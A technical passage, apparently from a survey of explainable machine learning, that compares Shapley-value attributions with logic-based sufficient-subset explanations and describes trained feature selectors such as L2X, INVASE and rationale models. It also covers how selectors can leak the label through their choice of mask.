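It is minimal if dropping any feature would break the guarantee. Researchers who explain models with formal logic call a minimal sufficient subset an *abductive explanation*, and they call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one. (Strong and weak relevance, in contrast, concern the labels across a whole dataset.)

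At c = 0, x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the only minimal sufficient subset is {c, x1}, which corresponds to the rule "if c is 0 and x1 is 1, the output is 1". At c = 0, x1 = 1, x2 = 1, both {c, x1} and {x1, x2} are minimal sufficient subsets. All three features are therefore relevant to the second prediction, even though a program that checked c first would never read x2.

Marques-Silva and Huang cite a proof that the features in minimal sufficient subsets are exactly those in contrastive explanations. So a feature is relevant in the logical sense if changing it can help to change the prediction, perhaps only together with other features.

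The four definitions give these results for the two inputs:

| Input (c, x1, x2) | Feature | Gradient | Effect of flipping it alone | Shapley value | In a minimal sufficient subset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | c | −1 | 1 becomes 0 | 1/4 | yes |
| | x1 | 1 | 1 becomes 0 | 3/8 | yes |
| | x2 | 0 | none | −1/8 | no |
| (0, 1, 1) | c | 0 | none | 0 | yes |
| | x1 | 1 | 1 becomes 0 | 3/8 | yes |
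| | x2 | 0 | none | 1/8 | yes |

For the first input, x2 counts as relevant only under the Shapley value. For the second, c counts as relevant only under the test of membership in a sufficient subset. Its Shapley value is zero because two effects cancel. Learning that c is 0 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 if only x1 is known, but lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if only x2 is known.

### The case against Shapley scores

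Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who work on logic-based explanation, see such disagreements as a serious flaw in Shapley values. They call a feature irrelevant if it is absent from every minimal sufficient subset. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they showed that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value and even outrank a relevant one, and that a relevant feature can have a value of zero. In the multiplexer, x2 is irrelevant for the first input but has a non-zero value, and c is relevant for the second but has a value of zero.

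A starker example appears in a later overview by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. It has two yes/no features, here called a and b. If a is 1, the output is always 1. If a is 0, the output is 3/2 when b is 1 and −1/2 when b is 0. For the input a = 1, b = 1, the value of a alone guarantees the prediction. The expected output is 3/4 with nothing known, 1 with a known, 5/4 with b known, and 1 with both known. The Shapley values are therefore:

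φ_a = 1/2·(1 − 3/4) + 1/2·(1 − 5/4) = 0

φ_b = 1/2·(5/4 − 3/4) + 1/2·(1 − 1) = 1/4

Feature a determines the prediction but scores zero, while b receives the entire attribution despite having no effect on the prediction. The zero also depends on the model's output for inputs with a = 0. If the output for a = 0, b = 1 were 1/2 instead of 3/2, φ_a would be 3/8, even though the output for every input with a = 1 would be the same.

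In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) measured how often an irrelevant feature has a larger Shapley value, ignoring sign, than a relevant one. They first tested two decision trees that other people had published. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, this happened for 151 of the 768 possible inputs, or about 20 percent. In a tree that predicts ripeness from features such as texture and colour, it happened for 82 of 486, or 17 percent. In five decision diagrams that they built from public datasets, it happened for 11.5 to 33.3 percent of the inputs tested.

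In one case from the meningitis tree, the patient is over five years old and has no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). The patient's age and area of residence are enough to guarantee the prediction, and so are age and the absence of vomiting. Petechiae are irrelevant, yet their score is −0.143, about three times the size of the 0.045 scores for area and vomiting.

These percentages show that the disagreement isn't limited to contrived functions. But the calculations weighted every combination of feature values equally, including some that may be rare or impossible among real patients, so they don't show how often a doctor would encounter this disagreement.

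### A different question

Huang and Marques-Silva also discuss objections to their argument, some of which came from comments on their earlier papers. One objection is that Shapley values and sufficient subsets may measure different things, in which case neither is wrong just because they disagree.

In the multiplexer, let p be the background probability that c is 1. Learning that x2 is 0 lowers the expected output by p/2 if c is unknown, and has no effect if c is already known to be 0. Since x2 comes before c in half of all orders, its Shapley value at the first input is −p/4. This is −1/8 if p is one half, −0.0025 if p is 1 percent, and zero if c is never 1. The score correctly measures how x2 shifts the expectations of someone who may not know c yet, but not whether x2 affects the output when c is 0.

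The same reading explains the meningitis case. For some other patients, petechiae alone guarantee the same prediction. The absence of petechiae therefore counts against that prediction on average, even though this patient's age and area of residence are enough to guarantee it.

Huang and Marques-Silva reply that if a decisive feature can score zero, they cannot see what meaning would stop such scores from misleading people. They also quote an influential 2010 paper by Strumbelj and Kononenko, which justified Shapley values partly because a feature with "no influence" on the prediction gets a score of zero. The formal property is weaker than that phrase suggests. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes a similar axiom, used for explaining neural networks, which requires a score of zero only if the function does not depend on the variable at all. The multiplexer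 depends on x2 when c is 1, so giving x2 a score of −1/8 when c is 0 does not violate such an axiom.

The counterexamples refute a common reading of the scores, in which zero means the feature didn't matter for that input and a large score means it decided the prediction. They are not an objection to using the Shapley value to divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

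### The choice of background

Another objection is that the critics tested only one version of the Shapley value. Some versions use a *baseline*, a single reference input that supplies the values of all unknown features. For the multiplexer input c = 0, x1 = 1, x2 = 0, an all-zero baseline gives x1 a score of 1 and the other two features 0, because only x1 differs from the baseline. The baseline c = 1, x1 = 0, x2 = 1 gives the switch c a score of 0, although flipping it would change the output, and gives x1 and x2 scores of equal size, 1/2 and −1/2. Huang and Marques-Silva say that baselines made the disagreements more frequent in their initial experiments, but they give no figures.

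When features are correlated, the choice of background also matters. Suppose a model outputs x1, and the data also contain x3, an exact copy of x1 that the model doesn't use. With a conditional background, knowing that x3 = 1 means x1 must also be 1, so x3 raises the expected output just as x1 does, and each gets a Shapley value of 1/4 when the output is 1. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that with this kind of background, a feature that never changes the output is guaranteed a score of zero only if the features are independent.

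The alternative is to draw the unknown features independently of the known ones. Then x3 scores 0 and x1 scores 1/2, which matches what the model uses. But this method runs the model on inputs where x1 and x3 differ, which never occur in the data. The conditional version is better for finding out what a feature reveals about the prediction, while the alternative is better for finding out which features the model uses.

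Both versions can give credit to features that have no statistical link to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes Shapley values, gradients and LIME for giving weight to such features, called suppressor variables. For example, if one sensor records a signal plus noise and another records only that noise, a good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading alone doesn't help predict the label, but the model's output depends on it for every input. Its score is wrong only if the reader takes it to mean that the second sensor is itself linked to the label.

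### New scores in 2025 and 2026

The critics no longer want to abandon Shapley values altogether. In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) keep the Shapley formula but change the value function v, setting v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient subset and to 0 if it isn't. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant in the logical sense.

For the multiplexer at c = 0, x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the new scores are 1/2 for c, 1/2 for x1 and 0 for x2. At c = 0, x1 = 1, x2 = 1, they are 1/6 for c, 2/3 for x1 and 1/6 for x2. The switch, c, gets some credit at both inputs. At the second input, x1 gets the most because it belongs to both minimal sufficient subsets.

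*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists several replacements that other researchers have proposed, including scores based on indices of voting power. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which mainly concerns explanations for database queries, accepts that the usual score has theoretical drawbacks and proposes a different family of measures derived from the Shapley value.

Scores based on sufficiency discard information that the usual scores keep. They are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature's value counted against the prediction. A set of features that fixes the prediction in 99 percent of cases gets a value of 0, the same as an uninformative set. If the output is a number, someone must also decide how small a change counts as no change.

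A guarantee over "every input" still requires choosing a background, because it depends on which inputs count as possible. Checking every input takes too long for complex models, so for these the critics' software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample. The subsets it calls "sufficient" are sufficient for that sample but may not be for other inputs.

In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues respond to the objection that the counterexamples rely on yes/no features or sudden jumps. They construct a model with two real-valued features whose output is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. One feature determines the prediction by itself but again scores zero, while the other scores 1/2.

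They also compare nuSHAP's feature rankings with those of SHAP, the standard software for estimating Shapley values, on eleven datasets. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, but their figures are more mixed. On a similarity measure where 1 means that the top features match perfectly, the average was 0 on images of handwritten digits, but 0.84 on the iris data and about 0.7 on mux6, a six-input multiplexer, whether or not the signs of the SHAP scores were ignored.

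Low similarity between the rankings wouldn't show which one was wrong. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading unless it is zero for exactly the irrelevant features, so any score that measures something other than sufficiency is likely to count as misleading. They also quote recent work that acknowledges the criticism but defends SHAP by its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its contribution to discoveries. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour and that the most significant conclusions based on SHAP need reassessment. Testing whether people make worse decisions with one score than with the other would show more directly whether a score misleads them than comparing rankings does.

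### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) starts from the question of whether a user can tell from a feature's score how the model would respond if that feature changed. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, or a hospital might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

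Their theorems cover every scoring method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

Shapley values have both properties. So do *integrated gradients*, which add up a model's slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the input.

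Two models with a single feature z show why these properties cause trouble. Suppose z is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 in the background data, and the input is z = 0.5. Model A outputs z. Its prediction is 0.5 and its average is 0, so completeness requires z to have a score of 0.5. Model B outputs −z when z is positive and 3z when z is negative. Its prediction is −0.5 and its average is −1, so z's score is also 0.5. Raising z slightly raises model A's output and lowers model B's, but every complete method gives z the same score in both.

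Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this construction works for any model behaviour in a chosen range around the input and any score. Some model has both, because its outputs outside that range can be adjusted until the average gives the chosen score.

It follows that a user cannot reliably choose between two candidate behaviours from the score alone. Suppose the user applies some rule to decide whether a model has behaviour 0 or behaviour 1. *Specificity* is the probability that the rule correctly accepts behaviour 0, and *sensitivity* is the probability that it correctly detects behaviour 1, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. The main theorem states that

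specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, which has a specificity and a sensitivity of one half, already reaches this limit.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that the background includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough, as ordinary neural networks are, to combine the chosen local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear.

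The theorem covers only the worst case, so scores may still work well for most trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and used the scores to predict either the direction in which the output would change or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

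This is stronger evidence against a common use of Shapley values than the logic-based counterexamples are, because it involves trained networks and tasks that users care about. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that near-zero values do not support that conclusion without further assumptions about the model.

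The theorems don't change the fact that Shapley values correctly divide the gap from the average. They don't cover sufficient subsets, which aren't scores of this kind. They also don't cover the multiplexer, whose features have only two values, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof would work for features with more than a few distinct values. The result also doesn't apply to gradients for sufficiently small changes, since gradients depend only on the model's behaviour at the input itself.

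A user can also avoid the problem by running the model on many altered inputs. For the multiplexer, flipping each feature once takes three extra runs. For ten continuous features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5 percent change in the features can change the output by more than 1 percent, with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms. This guarantee requires a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features tested together.

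## How is a model trained to select features for each input?

The methods in the previous section start again with every input, and some of them run the model thousands of times to explain one prediction. The alternative is to train a selector. Training takes time, but the selector then needs only one run for each new input.

### The shared objective

The selector and the predictor train together. Features that the mask leaves out reach the predictor as blanks, usually zeros. For an input x with target y, training tries to make this quantity small on average:

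loss(prediction from m ⊙ x, y) + λ·|m|

Here m is the mask, ⊙ multiplies each feature by its entry in the mask, |m| is the number of features kept, and λ is a penalty per kept feature that the modeller sets. Training therefore favors accurate predictions from few features. If λ is zero, the selector can keep every feature, which leaves an ordinary classifier. If y is the output of an existing model instead of the true label, the selector serves as an explainer of that model.

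For the multiplexer, one might expect the selector to keep c and whichever of x1 and x2 the function uses, at a price of 2λ. But there is a cheaper solution. The selector can keep x1 alone when c is 0 and x2 alone when c is 1, and the predictor can simply output the value it receives. The prediction is always right and costs only λ. The selector still has to read c, but c never appears in the mask, so a person who reads the mask as an explanation will not learn that the switch mattered. (The choice of mask has told the predictor what c was, and a mask can carry the answer itself in the same way.)

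### Why a zero-or-one mask blocks gradients

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. This fails when the selector affects the loss through a mask of zeros and ones.

Suppose the selector gives a feature a probability of 0.7 of staying in the mask. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the feature if the number is below 0.7. If it draws 0.4, raising the probability to 0.701 makes no difference, because the feature stays in either way. The loss is flat except where the mask flips, so its gradient can't be used to judge whether the feature was worth keeping.

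The average loss over all possible masks changes smoothly with the probabilities. Computing it exactly would require running the predictor on every mask, and a 30-word input has more than a billion possible masks. Researchers therefore estimate the gradient from sampled masks, in one of two main ways.

*Score-function gradients*, also called policy gradients or REINFORCE, keep the mask discrete. They multiply the loss by the slope of the sampled mask's log-probability, so that masks with a low loss become more likely. For example, suppose a feature has a 50 percent chance of being kept, and the loss is 1.0 with it and 1.2 without it. The true slope of the average loss with respect to that probability is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the probability should go up. A single sample gives an estimate of 1.0/0.5 = 2.0 if the feature is kept and −1.2/0.5 = −2.4 if it is dropped. These average to −0.2, but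 each is at least ten times too large in magnitude, and the first has the wrong sign.

Subtracting a fixed number, called a baseline, from the loss leaves the average estimate unchanged and can remove much of the noise. With a baseline of 1.1, the two estimates become (1.0 − 1.1)/0.5 and −(1.2 − 1.1)/0.5, which both equal −0.2.

*Relaxed sampling* instead lets the mask take values between 0 and 1 during training, so that a small change in a probability causes a small change in the loss. The usual tool is the *Concrete distribution*, also known as Gumbel-softmax. To pick one of d features with probabilities p_1 to p_d, it adds random noise G_i to each log-probability and computes

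C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to selecting a single feature. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and noise of 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, the result is (0.37, 0.54, 0.09) at a temperature of 1 and (0.02, 0.98, 0.00) at 0.1. The second feature has the largest weight both times, but at the lower temperature the other weights are almost zero. Because they aren't exactly zero, the predictor trains on slightly different inputs from those it receives once the masks are strictly zero or one.

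### L2X: a fixed number of features

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) used relaxed sampling to explain models that had already been trained. Its method, L2X, needs only the model's inputs and output probabilities. The user fixes a number k, and the selector is trained to pick, for each input, the k features that are most informative about the model's output, as measured by mutual information.

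Chen and colleagues prove that the ideal selector picks, for each input, the set S of features with the smallest expected value of log 1/p(y | x_S), where p(y | x_S) is the probability of the model's output given only the values of those features. With a base-2 logarithm, log 1/p(y | x_S) is the number of bits needed to encode the output for someone who knows those values. For the multiplexer at c = 0, x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the output is 1. Someone who knows only x1 gives this output a probability of 3/4, so encoding it takes 0.42 bit. It takes 1 bit if they know only c, and 2 bits if they know only x2. With k = 1, the ideal selector therefore picks x1. With k = 2, it picks c and x1, because encoding the output then takes 0 bits, whereas each of the other pairs needs 1 bit.

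For larger models, the true probabilities are unknown and there are too many subsets to compare. L2X therefore trains a selector and a predictor together:

1. The selector gives every feature a score for the current input.
2. The program draws k Concrete samples from those scores at a temperature of 0.1. For each feature, it keeps the largest value across the samples. The resulting mask has at most k entries close to 1, and fewer if two samples land on the same feature.
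3. The predictor receives the input multiplied by the mask and estimates the original model's output.
4. Gradient descent updates both networks to raise the log-probability that the predictor gives to that output.

On average, no predictor can give the output a higher log-probability than the true p(y | x_S) does. The predictor's average log-probability is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, up to a constant, and training raises this bound. After training, L2X stops drawing features at random and returns the k features with the highest scores.

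Chen and colleagues tested L2X on four artificial tasks. In three of them, the label depends on the same features for every input, through the product of two features, the sum of four squares, or the sum of four different curves. In the fourth, which resembles a noisy multiplexer, a switch feature takes values around −3 or +3 and determines which of two groups of four features sets the label. They trained a network on each task and compared how highly six explanation methods ranked the true features. L2X ranked them best on the switch task and the task with four curves, and tied for best with SHAP and DeepLIFT, another attribution method, on the product task. All the methods were nearly perfect on the squares task. L2X also explained 10,000 inputs faster than LIME or SHAP, even including its training time.

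The ranking test assumes that the trained networks used the true features and ignored the noise. Chen and colleagues inferred this from the networks' low error rates. If a network had used an irrelevant feature, a correct explanation of that network would have scored worse.

L2X was also tested on a network that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 90 percent accuracy. L2X picked ten words from each review, out of an average of 231. With all other words blanked out, the network gave the same label for 90.8 percent of the reviews. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4 percent of a sample of 500 reviews, compared with 83.3 percent for people who read the original reviews. For images of the digits 3 and 8, four of the 49 patches in each image were enough to reproduce a network's answer 95.8 percent of the time. These figures are for L2X alone, so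 they don't show whether a simpler method would have picked equally good words.

### INVASE: as many features as the input needs

A fixed k is awkward if some inputs need three features and others five. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, removed the limit by going back to score-function gradients. INVASE looks for the smallest set of features that gives the label the same probabilities as the full input does. Its objective for a mask m is

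KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_m) ) + λ·|m|

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to compare predictions with and without a feature, and x_m stands for the kept features. Yoon (2020), in *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, describes the training of three networks:

1. The selector gives each feature a probability of staying in the mask, and the program draws a zero or one for each.
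2. The predictor receives the kept features, along with the mask so that it can tell a blank from a real zero, and predicts the label.
3. The baseline network predicts the label from the full input.
4. The program subtracts the baseline network's loss from the predictor's loss and adds λ for each kept feature. The selector then becomes more likely to repeat masks with a low result and less likely to repeat those with a high one.
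5. The predictor and the baseline network learn from their own errors by ordinary gradient descent.

INVASE can penalize the exact number of selected features because no gradient has to pass through the mask. The baseline network's loss is the same whichever mask the selector draws, so subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the baseline's main purpose as reducing variance, as in the example with a baseline of 1.1. This is more accurate than the account in *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024), which presents the comparison with the baseline network as what pushes the selector towards masks whose predictions match those from the full input.

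Yoon used six artificial tasks with eleven independent features and 10,000 training cases each. Syn1 to Syn3 closely follow the L2X tasks in which the same features are relevant for every input. In each of Syn4 to Syn6, the sign of feature X11 determines which of two rules from Syn1 to Syn3 sets the label. For each method, the table gives the percentage of relevant features it found and then the percentage of its selections that were irrelevant.

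| Task | INVASE | L2X | LIME | Shapley values | Tree ensemble (static) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 99.8 / 10.3 | 79.5 / 21.8 | 40.7 / 49.4 | 65.2 / 31.9 | 54.7 / 39.0 |
| Syn5 | 84.8 / 1.1 | 74.8 / 26.3 | 41.1 / 50.6 | 62.9 / 33.7 | 56.8 / 37.5 |
| Syn6 | 90.1 / 7.4 | 83.3 / 16.7 | 50.5 / 49.5 | 71.2 / 28.8 | 60.0 / 40.0 |

The static tree ensemble made no mistakes on Syn1 to Syn3, while INVASE missed 8 percent of the relevant features in Syn3. As Domingos had found with RC, choosing features for each input brought no benefit when the same features were relevant to every input.

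Selecting a fixed number of features, k, for every input causes errors on Syn4, where three features matter when X11 is negative and five matter otherwise. With k = 4, L2X has to select at least one irrelevant feature when X11 is negative and leave out at least one relevant feature otherwise. When X11 was negative, 39 percent of its selections were irrelevant, and for other inputs it found only 75 percent of the relevant features. INVASE found nearly all the relevant features for both kinds of input, although about a quarter of its selections were irrelevant when X11 was negative.

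In Syn5, INVASE almost never selected the switch X11 when it was negative. Yoon argues that because the two rules share no other features, the predictor can in effect learn a separate network for each rule and apply whichever one fits the features it receives. Only the selector needs X11, so the mask can omit it, as in the multiplexer. Yoon counts this omission as a miss. Yoon's explanation seems incomplete, because the rules in Syn4 also share no other features, yet INVASE did select X11 there. Whether a mask includes the switch may therefore depend on the particular training run as well as on the data.

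Adding 89 irrelevant features made the tasks much harder. The share of relevant features that L2X found in Syn1 fell from 100 to 6.1 percent, and INVASE's share in Syn4 fell to 66.3 percent. INVASE's selections still helped prediction. On Syn4 with 100 features, a network trained on them had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.774 for a network given the correct static set and 0.558 for one given everything. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

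The gains on medical data were small. For 40,409 heart failure patients with 31 features each, INVASE raised the AUROC for five-year mortality from 0.730 to 0.740, but for three-year mortality only from 0.720 to 0.722, which is well within the variation between runs. It kept about 53 percent of the features for patients with diabetes and 39 percent for those without. The masks therefore vary between groups, but nobody can check whether they are right, because the features that matter for these patients are unknown.

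### Rationales for text

Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola brought the selector–predictor design to text in 2016. They wanted a classifier to come with a *rationale*, a short part of the text that is enough for a correct prediction. Their selector gives each word a probability, samples a zero-or-one mask and learns by REINFORCE. The penalty has two parts:

λ0·Σ m_i + λ1·Σ |m_i − m_{i+1}|

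The first part counts the selected words. The second counts the places where the mask changes between 0 and 1, so it favours phrases over scattered words. Five consecutive words in the middle of a review cause two changes, whereas five isolated words cause ten.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced REINFORCE with a relaxed mask that can still contain exact zeros and ones. Their HardKuma distribution draws a random number between 0 and 1, stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1, and then clamps values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. The selector controls the shape of the starting distribution for each word. With both shape parameters at 0.5, about 16 percent of draws end at exactly 0 and 21 percent at exactly 1. A formula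 gives these probabilities, so the program can calculate the expected length of the rationale and adjust the penalty until that length reaches a chosen percentage of the text. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) uses the same stretch-and-clamp step on a Concrete distribution.

Bastings and colleagues compared the methods on 220,000 beer reviews, with separate ratings for look, smell and palate. In a test set, people had marked the sentences that discussed each aspect. When each method selected 7 percent of the words to predict the palate rating, 89.8 percent of HardKuma's words fell inside the marked sentences, compared with 80.2 percent for Lei's method and 65.3 percent for the words with the most attention. For look and smell, HardKuma and Lei's method differed by less than two percentage points. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film review sentences,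 HardKuma reached 45.8 percent accuracy over five classes using about 40 percent of the text. The Bernoulli version, which samples strict zeros and ones, reached 42.2 percent, and a network that read all the text reached 47.4 percent.

A sufficient rationale can leave out words that also matter. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either may be enough. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes a 2019 remedy by Yu and others, in which an additional predictor is trained to recover the label from the words left out. The selector is trained to make that predictor fail, which encourages it to select both words. Treviso and Martins object that such rationales are longer and harder to understand, and that people rarely give every cause when they explain an event.

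### Sparse attention

Treviso and Martins avoid sampling altogether. They replace softmax in the classifier's attention with *sparsemax*, which Martins and Ramon Astudillo had introduced in 2016. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold t from every score and sets negative results to zero:

weight_i = max(score_i − t, 0)

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold t from each score and sets any negative result to 0, with t chosen so that the weights add up to 1. For three words with scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. For sparsemax, (1.2 − t) + (0.9 − t) = 1 gives t = 0.55, so the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and exactly 0. If the scores are closer, at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, t is about 0.07 and all three words keep some weight. The number of selected words therefore varies with the input and doesn't have to be set in advance. Small changes in the scores of the selected words change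 their weights smoothly, so the model can be trained with ordinary gradient descent.

The zeros barely reduce accuracy. On IMDB reviews, the sparsemax classifier gave weight to about 13 words per review and was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.8 percent for softmax. Bastings and colleagues found something similar using HardKuma for attention between pairs of sentences. Only 8.5 percent of the attention weights were non-zero, and accuracy fell from 86.5 to 85.5 percent.

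However, in Treviso and Martins's classifiers, a word with zero attention can still affect the prediction through its neighbours. These classifiers are recurrent networks, which read a text in order and build an internal state for each word that also reflects the words around it. Attention weighs these states rather than the words themselves. The rationale models of Bastings and colleagues avoid this problem because their mask removes words before the predictor reads the text.

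### Can a reader recover the prediction?

Treviso and Martins treat explanation as communication. An explainer sends a few words from the text to a "layperson", here a linear classifier that ignores word order. The communication succeeds if the layperson's prediction matches the original classifier's, even if both are wrong. The table gives success rates in percent for explainers of the same softmax classifier.

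| Words sent | SST (5 words) | IMDB (10) | Yelp reviews (10) | SNLI (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.41 | 67.30 | 58.27 | 75.83 |
| Largest gradient times input | 79.35 | 86.30 | 70.54 | 76.74 |
| Erasure | 80.12 | 92.17 | 78.72 | 77.88 |
| Most softmax attention | 84.18 | 93.06 | 81.00 | 78.66 |

Attention did best on all four datasets, and only random words did worse than gradients. Erasure also relies on attention, because it repeatedly removes the word with the most attention and reruns the classifier. The differences are small on SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On this dataset the layperson always receives the whole second sentence, which alone gives a success rate of about 74 percent.

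As messages got longer, success rose at first and then fell, because a layperson who receives every word is classifying the text itself and learns nothing about what the original classifier used.

Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a linear layperson together to maximise success. To stop the pair from inventing a code, they banned common function words such as "the" from the messages and hid the classifier's prediction from the explainer most of the time. They also trained the explainer to predict the classifier's internal representation. Two people then replaced the layperson for 200 texts from each dataset and saw the selected words as a shuffled word cloud.

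On IMDB, people recovered the classifier's output 96.75 percent of the time from the jointly trained explainer's messages, which averaged fewer than three words. They recovered it 89.25 percent of the time from five words chosen by softmax attention. On SNLI, people succeeded only 58.00 percent of the time with the jointly trained explainer, compared with 72.00 percent with softmax attention and 83.25 percent with words that other people had highlighted. The linear layperson, however, succeeded 93.50 percent of the time with the jointly trained explainer. The most likely reason is that the explainer and the layperson had learned to use words as signals that people didn't recognise, despite the precautions.

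The success on IMDB doesn't necessarily show that the explainer finds the reasons for the classifier's output, because the test only measures how well the explainer's selection conveys that output. An explainer that can tell which label the classifier chose could pick one strongly positive or negative word from the review, and a person would nearly always guess the label, even if the classifier had relied on something else.

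### Newer selectors

All these results come from 2020 or earlier, and the text experiments used recurrent and convolutional networks that are tiny by current standards. Newer work on text keeps the selector–predictor design but changes the networks, the training or the objective. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) applies the design to pre-trained language models and still penalizes long selections and scattered words. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) adapts it to transformers, the type of network those models use.

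*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) combines a straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax with knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. Straight-through sampling gives the predictor a strict zero-or-one mask but calculates gradients as if the mask were relaxed. This removes the mismatch between training and use, but the gradient estimates are biased, as Bastings and colleagues point out. The penalty is the squared difference between the rationale's length and a target length, so rationales that are too short are penalized as well as those that are too long.

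The training objective is also in dispute. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) argues for replacing maximum mutual information, the criterion behind L2X and most rationale methods, with one based on which parts of the input a network uses. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) examines the risk that training a selector and predictor together creates spurious correlations even in clean data.

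For tables, *DynaTab* (2026) describes INVASE alongside newer methods such as ProtoGate, which combines sparse feature selection with learned prototypes and is meant for biomedical data with many redundant features. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) presents a method that picks features step by step, with a learned probability of stopping, instead of using a selector that reads everything at once.

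*TabNSM* (2026) offers some evidence that a feature's relevance varies from row to row. Its network predicts numbers from tables and has a component designed to make features interact sparsely and differently for each row. In a heatmap of gradient-based scores on test data, some features are bright for most rows, but many rows also have their own small set of bright features. The scores are computed after training and are not a mask, so a dark cell means the feature had relatively little influence on that prediction, though the network may still have used it.

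## Can a selector pass on the answer through its choice of features?

A selector reads the whole input before it picks a mask, and the predictor can usually tell which features the mask kept. The choice of mask can therefore carry information beyond the values of those features. Suppose a selector keeps one corner pixel for every picture of a 3 and a different corner pixel for every picture of a 4. A predictor trained alongside it can learn to identify the digit from which pixel was kept, even if both pixels are always blank. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that trained selectors do this, and that the usual training objective rewards it.

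### One feature is enough

Their most striking example uses MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They limited L2X to one pixel per image, and its predictor still classified 96.0 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8 percent for a network given all 784 pixels. The brightness of a single pixel can't distinguish ten digits that accurately, so the selector must have identified the digit and passed on the answer through its choice of pixel.

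Jethani and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Lemma 1. They assume that the features determine the label without noise, that there are no more classes than features, and that the penalty grows with the number of features kept. The best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor then keeps at most one feature per input. The selector assigns each class its own feature, classifies the input, and keeps only the feature assigned to that class. Raising the penalty, the normal way to get a shorter explanation, doesn't discourage this encoding, because a genuine explanation would keep at least as many features.

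In the multiplexer example, all three selectors below allow perfect prediction, so the loss is just the penalty of 0.1 per kept feature.

| What the selector keeps | Features kept on average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| c and whichever of x1 and x2 the function uses | 2 | 0.20 |
| Only whichever of x1 and x2 the function uses | 1 | 0.10 |
| x1 if the output is 1, nothing if it is 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

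Under the last selector, the predictor can ignore the value of x1 and simply check whether anything arrived.

Noisy labels don't prevent a selector from passing on the answer through its choice of features. Ten features have 1,024 possible masks, and a predictor can attach a different probability to each one, so that keeping features 2 and 7 might stand for a 70 percent chance of label 1. *Hide&Seek* (2026) argues that the problem lies in the objective itself. The intended loss gives the predictor only the kept values, but the loss that researchers actually compute gives it the masked input, which also shows which entries are blank. The paper proves that, in a broad class of problems, the best selector and predictor under the intended loss are not the best under the computed one, because some other pair does better by exploiting the mask. Longer training or a better optimiser therefore won't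 fix the problem and may make it worse.

### Why the switch disappears

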